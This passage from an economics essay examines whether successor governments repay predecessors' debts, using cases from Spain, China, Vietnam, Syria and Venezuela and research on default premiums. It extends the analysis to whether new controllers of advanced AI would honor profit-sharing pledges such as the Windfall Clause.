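A successor that responds only to power should favor creditors who control something it needs, while one protecting its reputation should treat similar creditors alike. Real cases are harder to interpret because the unpaid debts often have a worse origin than the paid ones, and because a creditor who blocks new loans has much the same effect as a bad reputation. If lenders outside that creditor's control lend freely while the old debt is still unpaid, a bad reputation was probably not what kept the successor out of the market.

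| Successor | Creditor paid | Payment | What that creditor controlled | Creditors refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1834 | Holders of the Cortes bonds | New bonds for old ones | The London market for new loans | Lenders to Ferdinand VII, at least at first |
| China, 1987 | Britain | £23.5 million | The London bond market | American holders of old bonds |
| Vietnam, 1997 | United States | About $145 million | Trade, recognition and support for official loans | None comparable |
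| Syria, 2025–26 | World Bank | $15.5 million, paid by Saudi Arabia and Qatar | New development finance | Iran and Russia |

### Spain and the London Stock Exchange

The Cortes, Spain's parliament, borrowed abroad while it governed under a constitution from 1820 to 1823. A French army then restored King Ferdinand VII to absolute power, and he disowned the Cortes bonds and issued his own. When he died in 1833, the regency for his infant daughter inherited both sets of debts and soon faced a civil war against his brother.

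The regency needed new loans, but the London Stock Exchange barred new loans to any defaulter that had not made a satisfactory arrangement with its old creditors. Flandreau (2020), in *Vulture Diplomacy*, traces this rule to February 1827, during a wave of defaults that eventually included nine of the fifteen countries with bonds in London. Wealthy holders of the defaulted bonds, some of whom sat on the exchange's governing committee, persuaded the exchange to adopt it. A financier could still lend privately to a defaulter, but the other creditors would not defend his claim, so the government would have little reason to repay him.

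In April 1834 the regency authorized a loan of £2 million. The Spectator, a London weekly, predicted that the exchange would exclude the loan unless Spain recognized the Cortes bonds. By August, according to The Spectator's *Money Market* column, Spain had issued so many bonds on the Continent, and come so close to bankruptcy, that it could borrow only in London. The columnist thought the Cortes bondholders could negotiate only because of the exchange's rule.

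To support this, he cited Greece, whose latest bonds the exchange also kept off its official list. Britain, France and Russia had guaranteed those bonds, so buyers hardly needed to trust Greece, yet the bonds rarely traded. The rule could evidently keep a loan out of the market even when the borrower's reputation mattered little.

In August the bondholders unanimously rejected Spain's first proposal. A month later, The Spectator reported that a finance commission of the Cortes would recommend recognizing their bonds in full and repudiating what Ferdinand had borrowed since 1823. The bonds, which had sold for about 32% of face value in April and 44% in August, rose to 55%. The upper house then urged the government to recognize part of one of Ferdinand's loans as well, according to The Spectator. In November The Spectator expected any new lender to insist on a deal with the old bondholders,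 because the London market would otherwise stay closed to the loan.

The bondholders agreed in December to swap their bonds for stock in the new loan. The Spectator reported that the stock exchange's committee admitted the loan to its official list two days later, and that much of the English share went to repay the Rothschild bank for earlier advances to Spain.

Spain thus favored the creditors who controlled the market it needed. But the liberals in the Cortes also had political reasons to honor their own side's bonds and reject Ferdinand's. He had taken out one of his loans on his own responsibility while the constitutional government was still in office, and had spent it on an army to overthrow that government. Either motive could explain whom Spain chose to pay. The bondholders' power better explains why the proposed terms improved after they refused the first ones.

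In Portugal, London investors helped to install the successor, Dom Pedro, who fought his brother Miguel for control of the country between 1831 and 1833. Flandreau shows that investors financed Pedro on condition that he compensate the holders of an older Portuguese debt, and released the money in stages as he met agreed targets. After Pedro's side won, Portugal repudiated Miguel's own bonds, which prompted the French boycott of Portuguese loans.

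The exchange's rule also weakens the Latin American evidence that states repay to protect their reputations. Peru, Colombia and Mexico all settled their old debts before borrowing abroad again, as the signaling model predicts. But from 1827 the London exchange required them to do so, whatever individual lenders thought of them.

### British and American holders of China's old bonds

China is a better test because British and American investors bought parts of the same bond issues. *Confirming the Obvious* (Luo and Xiao 2021) explains that banks from four countries shared equally in the Huguang Railway loan of 1911. This was one of many loans that China's imperial and republican governments raised abroad before the Communists took power in 1949. Since 1953 the Communist government's policy has been to pay none of its predecessors' public debts. Its finance and foreign ministries confirmed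 this in January 1982.

Five years later, China paid Britain. In June 1986 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had told Hu Yaobang, the head of its Communist Party, that a settlement would give China access to the London bond market. Powell (1986) records in *Visits by Chinese officials to the UK including visit by Hu* that Hu did not think the problem would be very difficult to solve.

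Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Settlement of Mutual Historical Property Claims* (1987), China paid £23,468,008 in return for Britain's promise to drop its claims for bonds and seized property, but did not concede that the old debts were valid. Britain paid China $3.8 million to settle Chinese claims, including one for an oil tanker that Britain had requisitioned. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Settle Claims in China for Fraction of Value* reports that Britain accepted less than 8% of what it had claimed. China soon issued $200 million of bonds in London.

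Britain gave its private claimants more than £20 million. According to Hansard (1987), the record of Britain's parliament, bondholders qualified only if they were British and had acquired their bonds by June 4, the day before the agreement. The cutoff date kept other foreigners, such as Americans with Huguang bonds, from benefiting by selling their bonds to Britons who would then collect on them.

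American holders of the Huguang bonds had already sued, and in September 1982 a federal court in Alabama ruled that China owed them $41.3 million, about as much as China later paid to settle all the British claims. The Press' *China will not pay old debt* (1983) reports that China rejected the ruling and hinted that trade with the United States might suffer. The U.S. government had more to lose from a quarrel with China than from disappointing the bondholders, and that August the U.S. Department of Justice (1983) urged the court to set its judgment aside. In 1984 the court held that China was immune.

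Americans have kept trying to collect on China's pre-Communist bonds. The Economist's *American creditors say China should honour pre-Communist debts* describes a foundation that represents more than 20,000 bondholders and claims that Americans are owed over $750 billion. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the company Noble Capital for more than $11.5 billion, and the company appealed. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Does China Have to Pay Qing Dynasty Bonds?* points out that the last of the old bonds fell due in 1960, so China would probably also win on the ground that the claims are too late.

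Since 2020, China has been selling new dollar bonds to American institutions, which evidently do not expect to be treated like the holders of the 1911 bonds. By then China was rich and lenders could judge it by decades of its own borrowing, so their confidence does not prove that the repudiation was equally harmless in 1987. Still, China paid only the British government, which could open a market it wanted to use. If it had paid mainly to improve its general reputation, it would have had reason to offer Americans similar terms.

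### Vietnam and its defeated enemy's debts

In April 1997, Vietnam agreed to repay the United States about $145 million for South Vietnam's debts, including more than $8.5 million of interest within thirty days. It had an unusually good excuse not to pay, since the Communist North had fought American troops for years before defeating South Vietnam in 1975.

The U.S. Treasury Department's *United States and Vietnam Sign Debt Agreement* (1997) explains that the United States made the loans on easy terms between 1960 and 1975, for infrastructure and imports of farm products and other goods. It also gave South Vietnam about $1 billion in economic grants. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the agreement covered roads, power stations and grain but no direct military assistance. A debt for power stations that the new rulers had taken over is harder to call odious than one for weapons used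 against them. But the food and roads were also meant to support South Vietnam's defense, so the loans for them were hard to separate from military aid.

Vietnam had accepted these debts in principle in 1993, when it was still under a U.S. embargo and the United States had been blocking its access to international loans. Nguyen Manh Hoa, a finance ministry official, said Vietnam had to accept old debts to get new loans and cooperation agreements. The United States lifted the embargo in 1994 and established diplomatic relations in 1995. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the United States had also supported Vietnam's access to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

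Washington had therefore given up much of its leverage before the two governments signed the final agreement. The agreement followed months of talks about the amount, according to The Seattle Times' *Vietnam Paying U.S. Its War Debt* (1997). Vietnam could have stalled if it had cared only about the embargo and recognition, but it also wanted normal trading relations, which the United States could still withhold. The two countries did not sign a trade agreement until 2000. Vietnam may also have signed the debt agreement to look reliable to other lenders, since it was just starting to borrow from them again.

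Vietnam's other creditors got similar treatment. In December 1993 it reached an agreement with eleven governments, including the United States, on $544 million of debt. The Paris Club's *Vietnam Debt treatment* (1993) lists the terms they shared. The creditors canceled half of what Vietnam owed on ordinary credits, spread the rest over 23 years, and gave it 30 years to repay aid loans. This equal treatment is weak evidence that Vietnam was protecting its reputation, because the Paris Club exists partly to stop debtors from favoring one member over another. A debtor that cares only about its creditors' power may still treat them alike when they bargain together.

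### Syria since Assad's fall

Bashar al-Assad, Syria's dictator, fled to Russia in December 2024. Saudi Arabia and Qatar cleared the first of his government's debts in May 2025. It was one of the smallest, about $15.5 million of arrears to the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The payment made Syria eligible for new projects again, according to the World Bank (2025). It is weak evidence of Syria's own willingness to pay, because even a government that planned to default on everything else would accept such a gift.

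Syria took longer to deal with the rest of its debts. In November 2025, after a visit to Damascus, the International Monetary Fund was still offering to help it develop a strategy for the debts it had inherited (IMF 2025). On December 2, 2026, the finance minister, Mohammed Yisr Barnieh, told parliament that the debts to Iran and Russia were "odious" and that Syria would not "pay even a single dollar or a single Syrian pound" toward them. He did not say how large they were. The Jerusalem Post's *Syria refuses to pay back Assad-era debts to Russia, Iran* cites a World Bank report that put Syria's arrears to Iran at almost $17 billion at the end of 2024, more than a third of the country's current annual output. The same report put Syria's obligations to Russia at about $1.2 billion and recorded no arrears on them. Iran has reportedly sought as much as $50 billion.

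Barnieh put Syria's other public debt, domestic and foreign, at about $4.9 billion. He expected to sign a settlement soon with one of the creditors, the Islamic Development Bank. Syria would repay 20% of what it owed the bank and convert the other 80% into an interest-free loan over 15 years. If Syria paid the 20% immediately and the rest in equal yearly installments, the package would be worth about 61 cents on the dollar at a 10% discount rate. That is a 39% haircut, though the bank would eventually receive the full original sum.

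Leverage seems to have determined which creditors were paid. The World Bank and the Islamic Development Bank can finance reconstruction, while Iran lost its ally in Damascus when Assad fell. Before that, Iran had hoped to recover some of its money through a share of a Syrian phosphate mine and oil projects. But Iran and Russia also helped Assad fight the people who now govern Syria. Lenders who see Iran's and Russia's loans as a special case may think no worse of Syria for refusing to repay them, as Kremer and Jayachandran's model allows. Syria could then reject these debts and still have a reputation to protect with other lenders.

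Barnieh may not have ruled out repayment. ПРАЙМ's *Минфин Сирии не планирует платить по долгам перед Россией и Ираном* (2026) reports that he called the debts a political question for the foreign ministry. Коммерсантъ's *Сирия отказалась платить России по кредитам* (2026) quotes him as saying that Syria *cannot* pay anything, which would be easier to take back than a claim that the debts are odious. Russia still has more to bargain with than Iran, including a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council and membership of the Paris Club. If repayment depends on leverage, Russia should eventually get better terms than Iran, even though both supported Assad.

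### Is Venezuela's government a successor?

Delcy Rodríguez was Nicolás Maduro's vice president until American forces captured him in January 2026. Her government is a successor only in a narrow sense, because Venezuela is legally the same state and the same movement governs it. She cannot plausibly blame strangers for the unpaid debts. A government led by the opposition would much more clearly be a successor. Kargman notes in *Restructuring Venezuela’s Sovereign Debt and Rebuilding Its Economy Post-Maduro* that many people regard the political system as illegitimate because it sidelined the opposition after its overwhelming election victory in 2024.

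This continuity makes Venezuela useful for comparing the explanations. Lenders had little reason to think that more honest people had taken over, yet the Miami Herald's *Venezuela moves to restructure debt amid economic recovery push* reports that the benchmark bonds nearly doubled in value between January and mid-May. The largest change was in relations with Washington, and hopes of higher oil income may explain part of the rise.

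In 2017 the United States barred Americans from buying new Venezuelan government debt, which made it almost impossible to exchange old bonds for new ones. It also blocked dividends from CITGO, Venezuela's oil refiner in Texas. Rodríguez's government blames these sanctions for the default and says Venezuela was always willing to pay. The sanctions made payment harder, but the economy was already in deep recession, so Venezuela might well have defaulted without them.

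On May 5, 2026, the US Treasury issued a license allowing Venezuela to hire advisers on its debts, and eight days later Venezuela announced a restructuring. Shen (2026), in *Green Light, Red Tape*, explains that the license did not authorize a settlement or any payments, so Washington could still block a deal it disliked. The license also excluded residents of China. The United States protected Venezuelan oil money from creditors only if it was paid to or held by the United States, a narrower protection than Iraq had after 2003. Shen concludes that these limits give the United States considerable leverage over both Venezuela and its creditors.

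Recognition matters because a settlement is worth little if its signers cannot bind the state. American courts generally follow the president's view of who represents a foreign country, and New York law governs Venezuela's sovereign bonds. In 2019 Washington withdrew recognition from Maduro, and opposition appointees took charge of CITGO. Washington now deals with Rodríguez, and the head of the American embassy attended her speech on the debt in December, according to Infobae. If the opposition came to power later, it might challenge her settlement, although Taft's reasoning in the Tinoco case would count against such a challenge.

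Venezuela cannot pay all its creditors in full. La República's *Venezuela calcula deuda total en US$237.500 millones en medio de reestructuración* (2026) reports that the finance ministry expects $12.8 billion in net oil and gas income this year, rising to $18.4 billion in 2031. Interest at 5% on the official debt of $237.5 billion would be $11.9 billion a year, or 93% of this year's income. The government must therefore decide how to divide the losses among creditors with very different kinds of power.

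| Type of claim | Official amount, in billions | What the creditors might use as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial obligations, probably including bonds | $116.5 | New private credit |
| Non-financial debts of the state oil company | $67.3 | Supplies and services, if they still do business with it |
| Arbitration awards | About $26 | Court claims on CITGO |
| Debts to governments | About $23 | For China, control of accounts that receive oil money |
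| Debts to international institutions | About $4 | New official loans |

Much of this leverage depends on American permission. Creditors have pursued more than $20 billion in claims against CITGO, whose assets are worth an estimated $13 billion. In November 2025 a Delaware court approved CITGO's forced sale for roughly $8 billion to an affiliate of Elliott, the fund that had earlier extracted payments from Panama and Peru. But as of May 2026 the sale could not proceed without US Treasury approval, and an appeal was pending. China's main state lender arranged for the proceeds of Venezuelan oil sales to go into an account it controls, which would normally get it paid before bondholders. Washington could weaken that advantage by influencing where Venezuela sells its oil.

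Rodríguez has threatened to reject commercial debts that arose from corruption, and three months before her December speech her government hired a firm to audit what it owes. If auditors find the same kind of fraud in two contracts, and Venezuela pays only the supplier it still needs, that will be evidence that the supplier's leverage influenced the decision. If Venezuela reduces its debts to creditors with and without leverage by similar proportions, that would be better evidence that it wants a good reputation with lenders generally, unless the Paris Club or Washington has insisted on equal treatment.

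## Whether lenders hold a new government to the old one's record

Paying an inherited debt improves a successor's reputation only if lenders would otherwise hold the old default against it. Suppose lenders saw a 20% chance that the old government would repay a new loan, while new governments in similar countries have a 60% chance on average. Their estimate for the successor should lie somewhere between the two:

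successor's chance = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 60%

The weight w measures how much of the old record carries over to the new government. If w is 1, lenders see a 20% chance that the successor is a reliable borrower, and it has a lot to gain by proving them wrong. If w is 0, they put that chance at 60% even if it pays nothing on the old debt. Most of the statistical evidence is about how long a default hurts a country, which bears only indirectly on w because governments also change during that time.

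### How long lenders remember a default

*Default premium* (Catão and Mano 2017) challenged a long line of research suggesting that lenders soon forget a government's past record. *How Sovereign Debt Has Worked* (Lindert and Morton 1989) had concluded that investors "seem to pay little attention" to it. Countries that kept paying through the 1930s and the Second World War borrowed hardly more cheaply in later decades than countries that had defaulted. *Have Commercial Banks Ignored History* (Özler 1993) found that some past defaults raised the price of later loans, but Catão and Mano put the average difference at only about a quarter of a percentage point.

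These findings don't show that default is harmless. Many of the countries that defaulted in the 1930s had settled by the 1950s, and most had changed governments since defaulting. Lenders may have forgotten the defaults, accepted the settlements as sufficient, or decided not to hold new governments responsible for what old ones did. A successor would have had little reason to pay only if the last explanation is right.

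Tomz (2007) argues in *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt* that lenders have cared about reputation all along, drawing on archives in nine countries and records of all sovereign borrowers over three centuries. In his theory, lenders treat first-time borrowers differently from experienced ones, and a government's reputation changes when it acts unexpectedly. If so, a default in a deep slump should damage a government's reputation less than one in good times, and a successor should gain most by paying a debt that lenders expected it to disown. Tomz found surprisingly little evidence that creditors colluded to keep defaulters from borrowing, although the London Stock Exchange's 1827 rule looks very much like collusion.

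Catão and Mano measured the cost of a bad record with more data than earlier researchers had. They collected about 3,000 yearly observations of the interest rates governments paid, from 68 countries according to the IMF (2015), covering 1870–1938 and 1970–2014. They then estimated how much of each country's spread, the difference between its interest rate and that on a safe bond of similar length, came from debt, growth and other economic conditions, and how much came from its credit history. They measured credit history by the share of past years the country had spent in default, the time since its last default, and how recently it had settled.

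In the earlier period, a bad credit history added 2.5 percentage points to a country's interest rate when it returned to the market, and still added 1.5 points five years later. In the later period it added 3.5 points at first and 2 points after five years. A government that had to refinance debts worth 40% of national output at a premium of 3.5 points would pay an extra 1.4% of output a year.

But countries paid these premiums *after* settling, so the premiums can't measure the benefit of settling. A successor deciding whether to pay needs to know how much worse its terms would be if it refused. The closest evidence in this study is that countries that took longer to settle paid higher premiums. That could be a reason to settle early, or the countries in the deepest trouble may have taken longest.

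Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, found that the size of lenders' losses also matters. They calculated these losses, known as haircuts, for all 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders in 68 countries from 1970 to 2010, and compared them with later bond spreads in 47 countries. In their main estimate, each percentage point of haircut was associated with a spread 0.0675 percentage points higher in the first year after the final restructuring and about 0.032 points higher in the fourth and fifth years. For a 40% haircut, the increase would be about 2.7 points in the first year and 1.3 points in the fourth and fifth.

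When they recorded only whether a country had restructured, as most earlier researchers had done, the effect disappeared after two years. Those earlier researchers may have thought lenders forgot quickly because they averaged countries that had merely postponed some payments with countries that had wiped out most of their debts. Gill similarly criticizes statistical work that counts a repudiation and a negotiated restructuring as the same event.

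Cruces and Trebesch also looked at how long countries took to borrow again after 67 final restructurings. The average was 2.3 years when the haircut was below 30% and 6.1 years when it was above. After allowing for income, debt and other differences, they estimated that each extra point of haircut reduced a country's chance of returning to the market in any given year by about 2.4%. For 30 extra points the effect compounds to

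1 − e^(−0.024 × 30) = 51%

This fits poorly with Cole and colleagues' model, in which any payment large enough to identify a patient government is as good as a larger one, and better with Amador and Phelan's later model. But Catão and Mano found that past haircuts made no significant difference once they controlled for the length of the default, the country's debt and similar facts, which together explained nearly 90% of the haircut. They point out that competing lenders care about future losses, because a bank that charged extra to recover old ones would lose the business to a bank that had none. On their evidence, settling quickly might help a successor more than settling generously.

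The figures for exclusion from borrowing are also less reliable than those for interest rates. Suppose a government borrows $5 million from a new bank while repaying $8 million to its old ones. Its total debt falls, so a researcher looking only at totals would conclude that nobody will lend to it. Graf von Luckner and Horn avoided this error by tracking 1,886 individual creditors. About two-thirds of defaulting governments borrowed from a private foreign lender within a year, well before they restructured, and the median wait was nine months.

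Defaulting still sharply reduced those governments' access to credit. More than half of their private foreign creditors never lent to them again. New credit fell by 53% on average and by about 90% in the fourth year, and it took more than a decade to recover fully. Bond buyers were slow to return, and much of the new money came from lenders that specialize in troubled countries. Many lending relationships end without a default, so the share of creditors that never returned is hard to interpret alone. The fall in credit is better evidence, because Graf von Luckner and Horn estimated it by comparing defaulters with other borrowers.

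### When the leader who defaulted has gone

If lenders blame the leader who defaulted rather than the country, a change of leader should be enough to restore credit. McGillivray and Smith, in *Punishing the Prince* (2008), argue that foreigners often do punish the leader, and stop when the leader falls. This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who defaults, which in turn gives leaders who are easy to remove a reason to repay.

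After American states defaulted on their bonds in the 1840s, George Peabody, a banker who had organized the sale of many of those bonds, helped coordinate campaigns against politicians who supported default. Voters removed many of these politicians, and several states recovered their credit. But most of the states also settled with their bondholders, so their credit may have recovered because of the payments rather than because the legislators were new.

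McGillivray and Smith ran a statistical test on 7,098 monthly observations of national bond indices, which track the value of a country's bonds. They sorted countries by the size of the leader's "winning coalition", the supporters a leader needs to stay in power, which is typically small for dictators and large for elected leaders. Their records of defaults gave only the year, so they counted a fall of 10% or more in the index in a single month as a sign of default. The table shows their estimates of an index's value one month after it stood at 100.

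| What happened during the month | Smallest coalitions | Largest coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| The leader stayed, with no earlier crash | 100.9 | 101.0 |
| The leader left, with no earlier crash | 83.3 | 100.4 |
| The leader left after an earlier crash | 105.0 | 102.2 |

Where leaders depend on few supporters, investors seem to judge the individual. Bonds lost about a sixth of their value when a leader with a clean record left, because investors didn't know what the next one would do. They gained 5% when the departing leader had presided over a crash. In the formula, w is well below 1 for these countries. Where leaders depend on many supporters, the differences are too small to be statistically significant. McGillivray and Smith argue that this is because every leader in such a country faces the same pressure to pay, so investors have little reason to care who is in office.

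Investors may expect a settlement when a bad leader leaves, as they seem to have done in Venezuela when Maduro fell, so the gain that follows does not prove that a successor can refuse to pay. A successor that then refused could lose the goodwill it arrived with. Only the price of its new loans while the old debt was still unpaid could show that lenders had pardoned it.

The test also depends on very few cases. Of the 130 monthly falls of 10% or more in the data on individual bonds, only 32 were in countries in the lower part of the coalition scale. When McGillivray and Smith added their fullest set of economic controls to a related test, only seven changes of leader in such countries remained. Many crashes are also not defaults. McGillivray and Smith themselves call the evidence preliminary.

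They also ran laboratory experiments in which leaders played a prisoner's dilemma on behalf of their teams, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. A change of leader gave teams that had stopped cooperating a chance to start again. This supports the idea that people can distinguish a leader from a group. But the new leaders inherited no unpaid debts, so the experiments do not test whether other teams would still have trusted a new leader who refused to pay one.

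*Sovereign Risk and Government Change* provides better data on ordinary changes of government, using monthly bond spreads and prices of insurance against default for 74 developing countries from 1994 to 2015. Neither elections in general nor victories by a particular side significantly changed what governments paid to borrow. Victories by left-leaning parties did make prices more volatile, especially just after the new government took office, but investors' estimates became more precise as they saw what it did. Investors therefore seem to move fairly soon from guessing about a new government to judging it by its own conduct. This is encouraging for a successor that behaves well, but most of these governments had not inherited a default.

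Catão and Mano's results suggest that the country's past plays a larger role. The two economists count a country's years in default under every earlier government, and find that countries with more of those years pay more to borrow. Lenders may be blaming new rulers for old defaults, or the countries may have lasting problems that each new ruler inherits.

### Official lenders and unpaid arrears

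Poor countries borrow mostly from other governments and international institutions, which may judge them differently than private lenders do. *Lending to developing countries* (Fløgstad and Nordtveit, 2014) studies official loans to 118 countries from 1972 to 2011. It compares each country with itself in other periods, adjusting for worldwide changes, and measures default by arrears, the payments a country has missed and still owes.

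When arrears rose by 16 percentage points of foreign debt, a typical variation in the data, loans on easy terms from governments fell by about 0.8% of national output, and those from international institutions fell by about 0.5%. The drop in government loans was large, since they averaged only 1.1% of output. The researchers had expected no drop, because loans on easy terms are meant to help poor countries. Part of the link may arise because a country that can't get new loans is more likely to miss payments.

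Official lenders seemed to respond to recent arrears more than to old ones. Higher arrears in one year were followed by less lending the next, but arrears in one five-year period had no significant effect on loans in the next. This would give a successor a strong reason to clear outstanding arrears, even those a previous government incurred, and little reason to worry about defaults that its predecessors had already resolved. Syria's return to World Bank lending after Saudi Arabia and Qatar paid its arrears fits this pattern. International institutions also lent more to countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations, so a successor that aligns itself with the United States may get more loans for reasons unrelated to its debts.

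### Separating repayment from reform

All these studies have trouble separating a government's record from its circumstances. Catão, Fostel and Kapur (2008), in *Persistent Gaps and Default Traps*, show that lenders could charge a premium after default without blaming anyone. In their model, lenders cannot see how badly the economy has been hit. After a default, they infer that it is weaker than they thought, and because slumps tend to last, they expect slow growth and charge more. The higher interest makes another default more likely. A successor would inherit this premium along with the economy, and could not reduce it by denouncing its predecessor.

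Governments that settle old debts have often also reformed their finances. For example, the United States gained the power to tax imports shortly before it funded its debts. Lenders might therefore be offering better terms because of the reform rather than the settlement. The invented interest rates below show how misleading a simple comparison can be.

| New government | Settles the old debt | Leaves it unpaid |
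|---|---|---|
| Reforms its finances | 5% | 7% |
| Does not reform them | 9% | 10% |

Someone who compared a government that both settled and reformed with one that did neither would wrongly conclude that settling saved 5 points. The true saving is 2 points for a government that reforms and 1 point for one that does not. To measure this, researchers would need new governments with similar taxes, deficits and growth, only some of which settled.

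Fløgstad and Nordtveit partly tested whether policy reforms explain the link between arrears and loans on easy terms. They controlled for participation in a debt relief program, begun in 1996, that required the governments of heavily indebted poor countries to clear their arrears and meet policy conditions. The link barely changed, so reforms under that program do not explain it, though other reforms might.

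Even among reforming governments with similar taxes and deficits, those that choose to settle may be the most committed to reform, and lenders may see signs of this that statistics miss. Researchers usually solve such problems by finding cases in which people had no choice, but a government that pays because a court forces it to reveals nothing about its willingness to pay, which is what lenders want to know. The most useful cases would be those in which an outside event, such as a change in a creditor country's sanctions, allowed a successor to settle but did not force it to.

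Another comparison would test whether blame carries over at all. Let H be the haircut in the last restructuring, and let N be 1 if a new government has taken office since then and 0 otherwise. Then

spread = a + b × H + c × N + d × H × N + the effects of debt, taxes and growth

If lenders hold the new government fully responsible, d is zero. If they pardon it completely, d equals −b, and the haircut no longer affects its spread. Using Cruces and Trebesch's first-year figure for b, a new government held fully responsible for its predecessor's 40% haircut would pay an extra 2.7 points. Cruces and Trebesch found that their results held when they allowed for changes of government, so new governments do not account for the link between haircuts and spreads. But only an estimate of d would show whether the link is weaker for new governments.

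Graf von Luckner and Horn's study, from November 2025, has the most promising data for such tests. It controls for many differences between borrowers and lenders, but it measures what happens after a default, not what a successor gains by settling one. Its loan records could also help measure that gain. Two banks considering a loan to the same new government in the same month are assessing the same taxes, deficits and growth prospects. If the bank that lost money under the old government refuses and the other lends, the country's finances are unlikely to be the reason. If the first bank's lending then recovers after a settlement while the second's stays the same, the settlement is probably the reason. This comparison would still miss any effect on reputation that both banks shared, because a settlement that made both equally willing to lend would look the same in the data as a reform.

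## Whether a new controller of advanced AI would honor inherited pledges

Lenders study a new government because they may lend to it again. Someone who gained control of the most capable AI systems might never need a loan, but could still inherit other people's promises. A sharing pledge is a promise to divide the benefits or power of advanced AI, and it is made before anyone knows who will control that AI. The people who sign one may not control the AI when the pledge falls due. A company can change owners or sell its best systems, a government can nationalize the company, and a rival can overtake both.

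Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that they aim to benefit humanity. A new controller could claim to honor almost any of these broad promises, since they specify no amount or recipient.

### The Windfall Clause and Anthropic's fund

The best-developed pledge that names an amount is the Windfall Clause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the reference entry *Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. The rates rise with profits, as they do with tax brackets. The table applies the illustrative rates to an imagined company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

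| Profit as a share of world output | Share donated | Company's profit in this bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would donate $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket.

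*The Windfall Clause* suggests that companies might sign a pledge to share windfall profits because it costs little while a windfall is unlikely. The benefits start at once, since signing could please customers, attract researchers and make governments less inclined to seize the company. The paper cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages. But by the time the payments fall due, the signers have already enjoyed the goodwill, much as an old regime has already spent the money it borrowed. Whoever is then in charge inherits the obligation without those earlier benefits.

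In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a pledge that does not depend on a windfall. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports an expected stock market value of $1.5 trillion, which would make the first 5% worth $75 billion. Pollard and Grantham-Philips's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that, with earlier commitments, roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good.

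The people who made this pledge could lose control of the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on many matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. The company's stock market filing allows for a time when most of the founders have left and their extra votes are gone. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's special shares.

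Under those provisions, adding shares is at the board's discretion, so a new board could decline to add any more without breaking a promise. Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, so whoever controlled the company would presumably control the fund's spending. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom Pollard and Grantham-Philips interviewed, called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future."

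### How a pledge differs from a debt

The people who would benefit from the Windfall Clause or Anthropic's fund have lent nothing, so they cannot refuse to lend again or point to money the company took from them. There is also no bond whose price would show how likely they are to receive anything. Anthropic's shares will have a market price once they trade publicly, but that price will reflect the company's value, whatever the fund does with its stake.

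The beneficiaries also cannot resell their claims. A foreigner who fears that a government will pay only its own citizens can sell a bond to one of them. A farmer in Kenya who expects a share of American AI profits has nothing to sell, so a controller could easily pay its own citizens and refuse everyone else.

Issuing a pledge as tradable certificates could make it easier to enforce, but many people might sell theirs for too little. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from a group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, describes how Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. Certificates in an AI windfall might likewise end up with people powerful enough to make the controller pay, after the intended beneficiaries had sold them.

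A pledge between rivals is more like a loan. If two powers agree to share whatever advanced AI brings, each gives up its chance of taking everything. The one that falls behind has already helped the other by holding back, and it may be unable to undo that.

A new controller might object that the signers had no right to make the pledges. Sack's tests for odious debt would rarely support this objection to a pledge that benefits the public. The objection would be stronger if two autocrats had divided the world's future resources between themselves.

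### When breaking the pledge wins everything

Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The winner will control 10,000 units, and the loser will fall to 1. If they share, each will have 5,000.

Forethought assumes that both countries value r units at log₁₀(r), so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning all 10,000 units is then worth 4, and losing, which leaves 1 unit, is worth 0. An even chance of each is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so a guaranteed 5,000 is far better than the gamble.

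Sharing becomes less attractive to a country as it pulls ahead. A country with probability p of winning everything will accept no less than 10⁴ᵖ units. The last column of the table gives the corresponding minimum for a country that values every unit equally.

| Leader's chance of winning everything | Least it would accept if it cares about orders of magnitude | Least it would accept if it values every unit equally |
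|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 9,000 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 9,500 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9,900 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In Forethought's example, the leader favors an equal split only until its chance of winning reaches about 92%. Forethought concludes that rivals should make such deals early, while neither knows who will win. But a leader that signed early would not sign the same deal again once its chance reached 99%, and a new leader who never signed it would have even less reason to feel committed.

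States usually keep their agreements partly because they fear sanctions and damage to their reputation. Forethought argues that these threats no longer matter if breaking the agreement brings a decisive strategic advantage, since nobody else would then be strong enough to punish the winner. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a defaulter can do without lenders only if it has somewhere safe to keep its savings, but a controller that already had everything would need neither lenders nor a safe place to save.

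The settlement inequality from the debt models gives a rough idea of how much a controller would have to need other people. It says that paying is worthwhile if

s < βb ÷ (1 − β)

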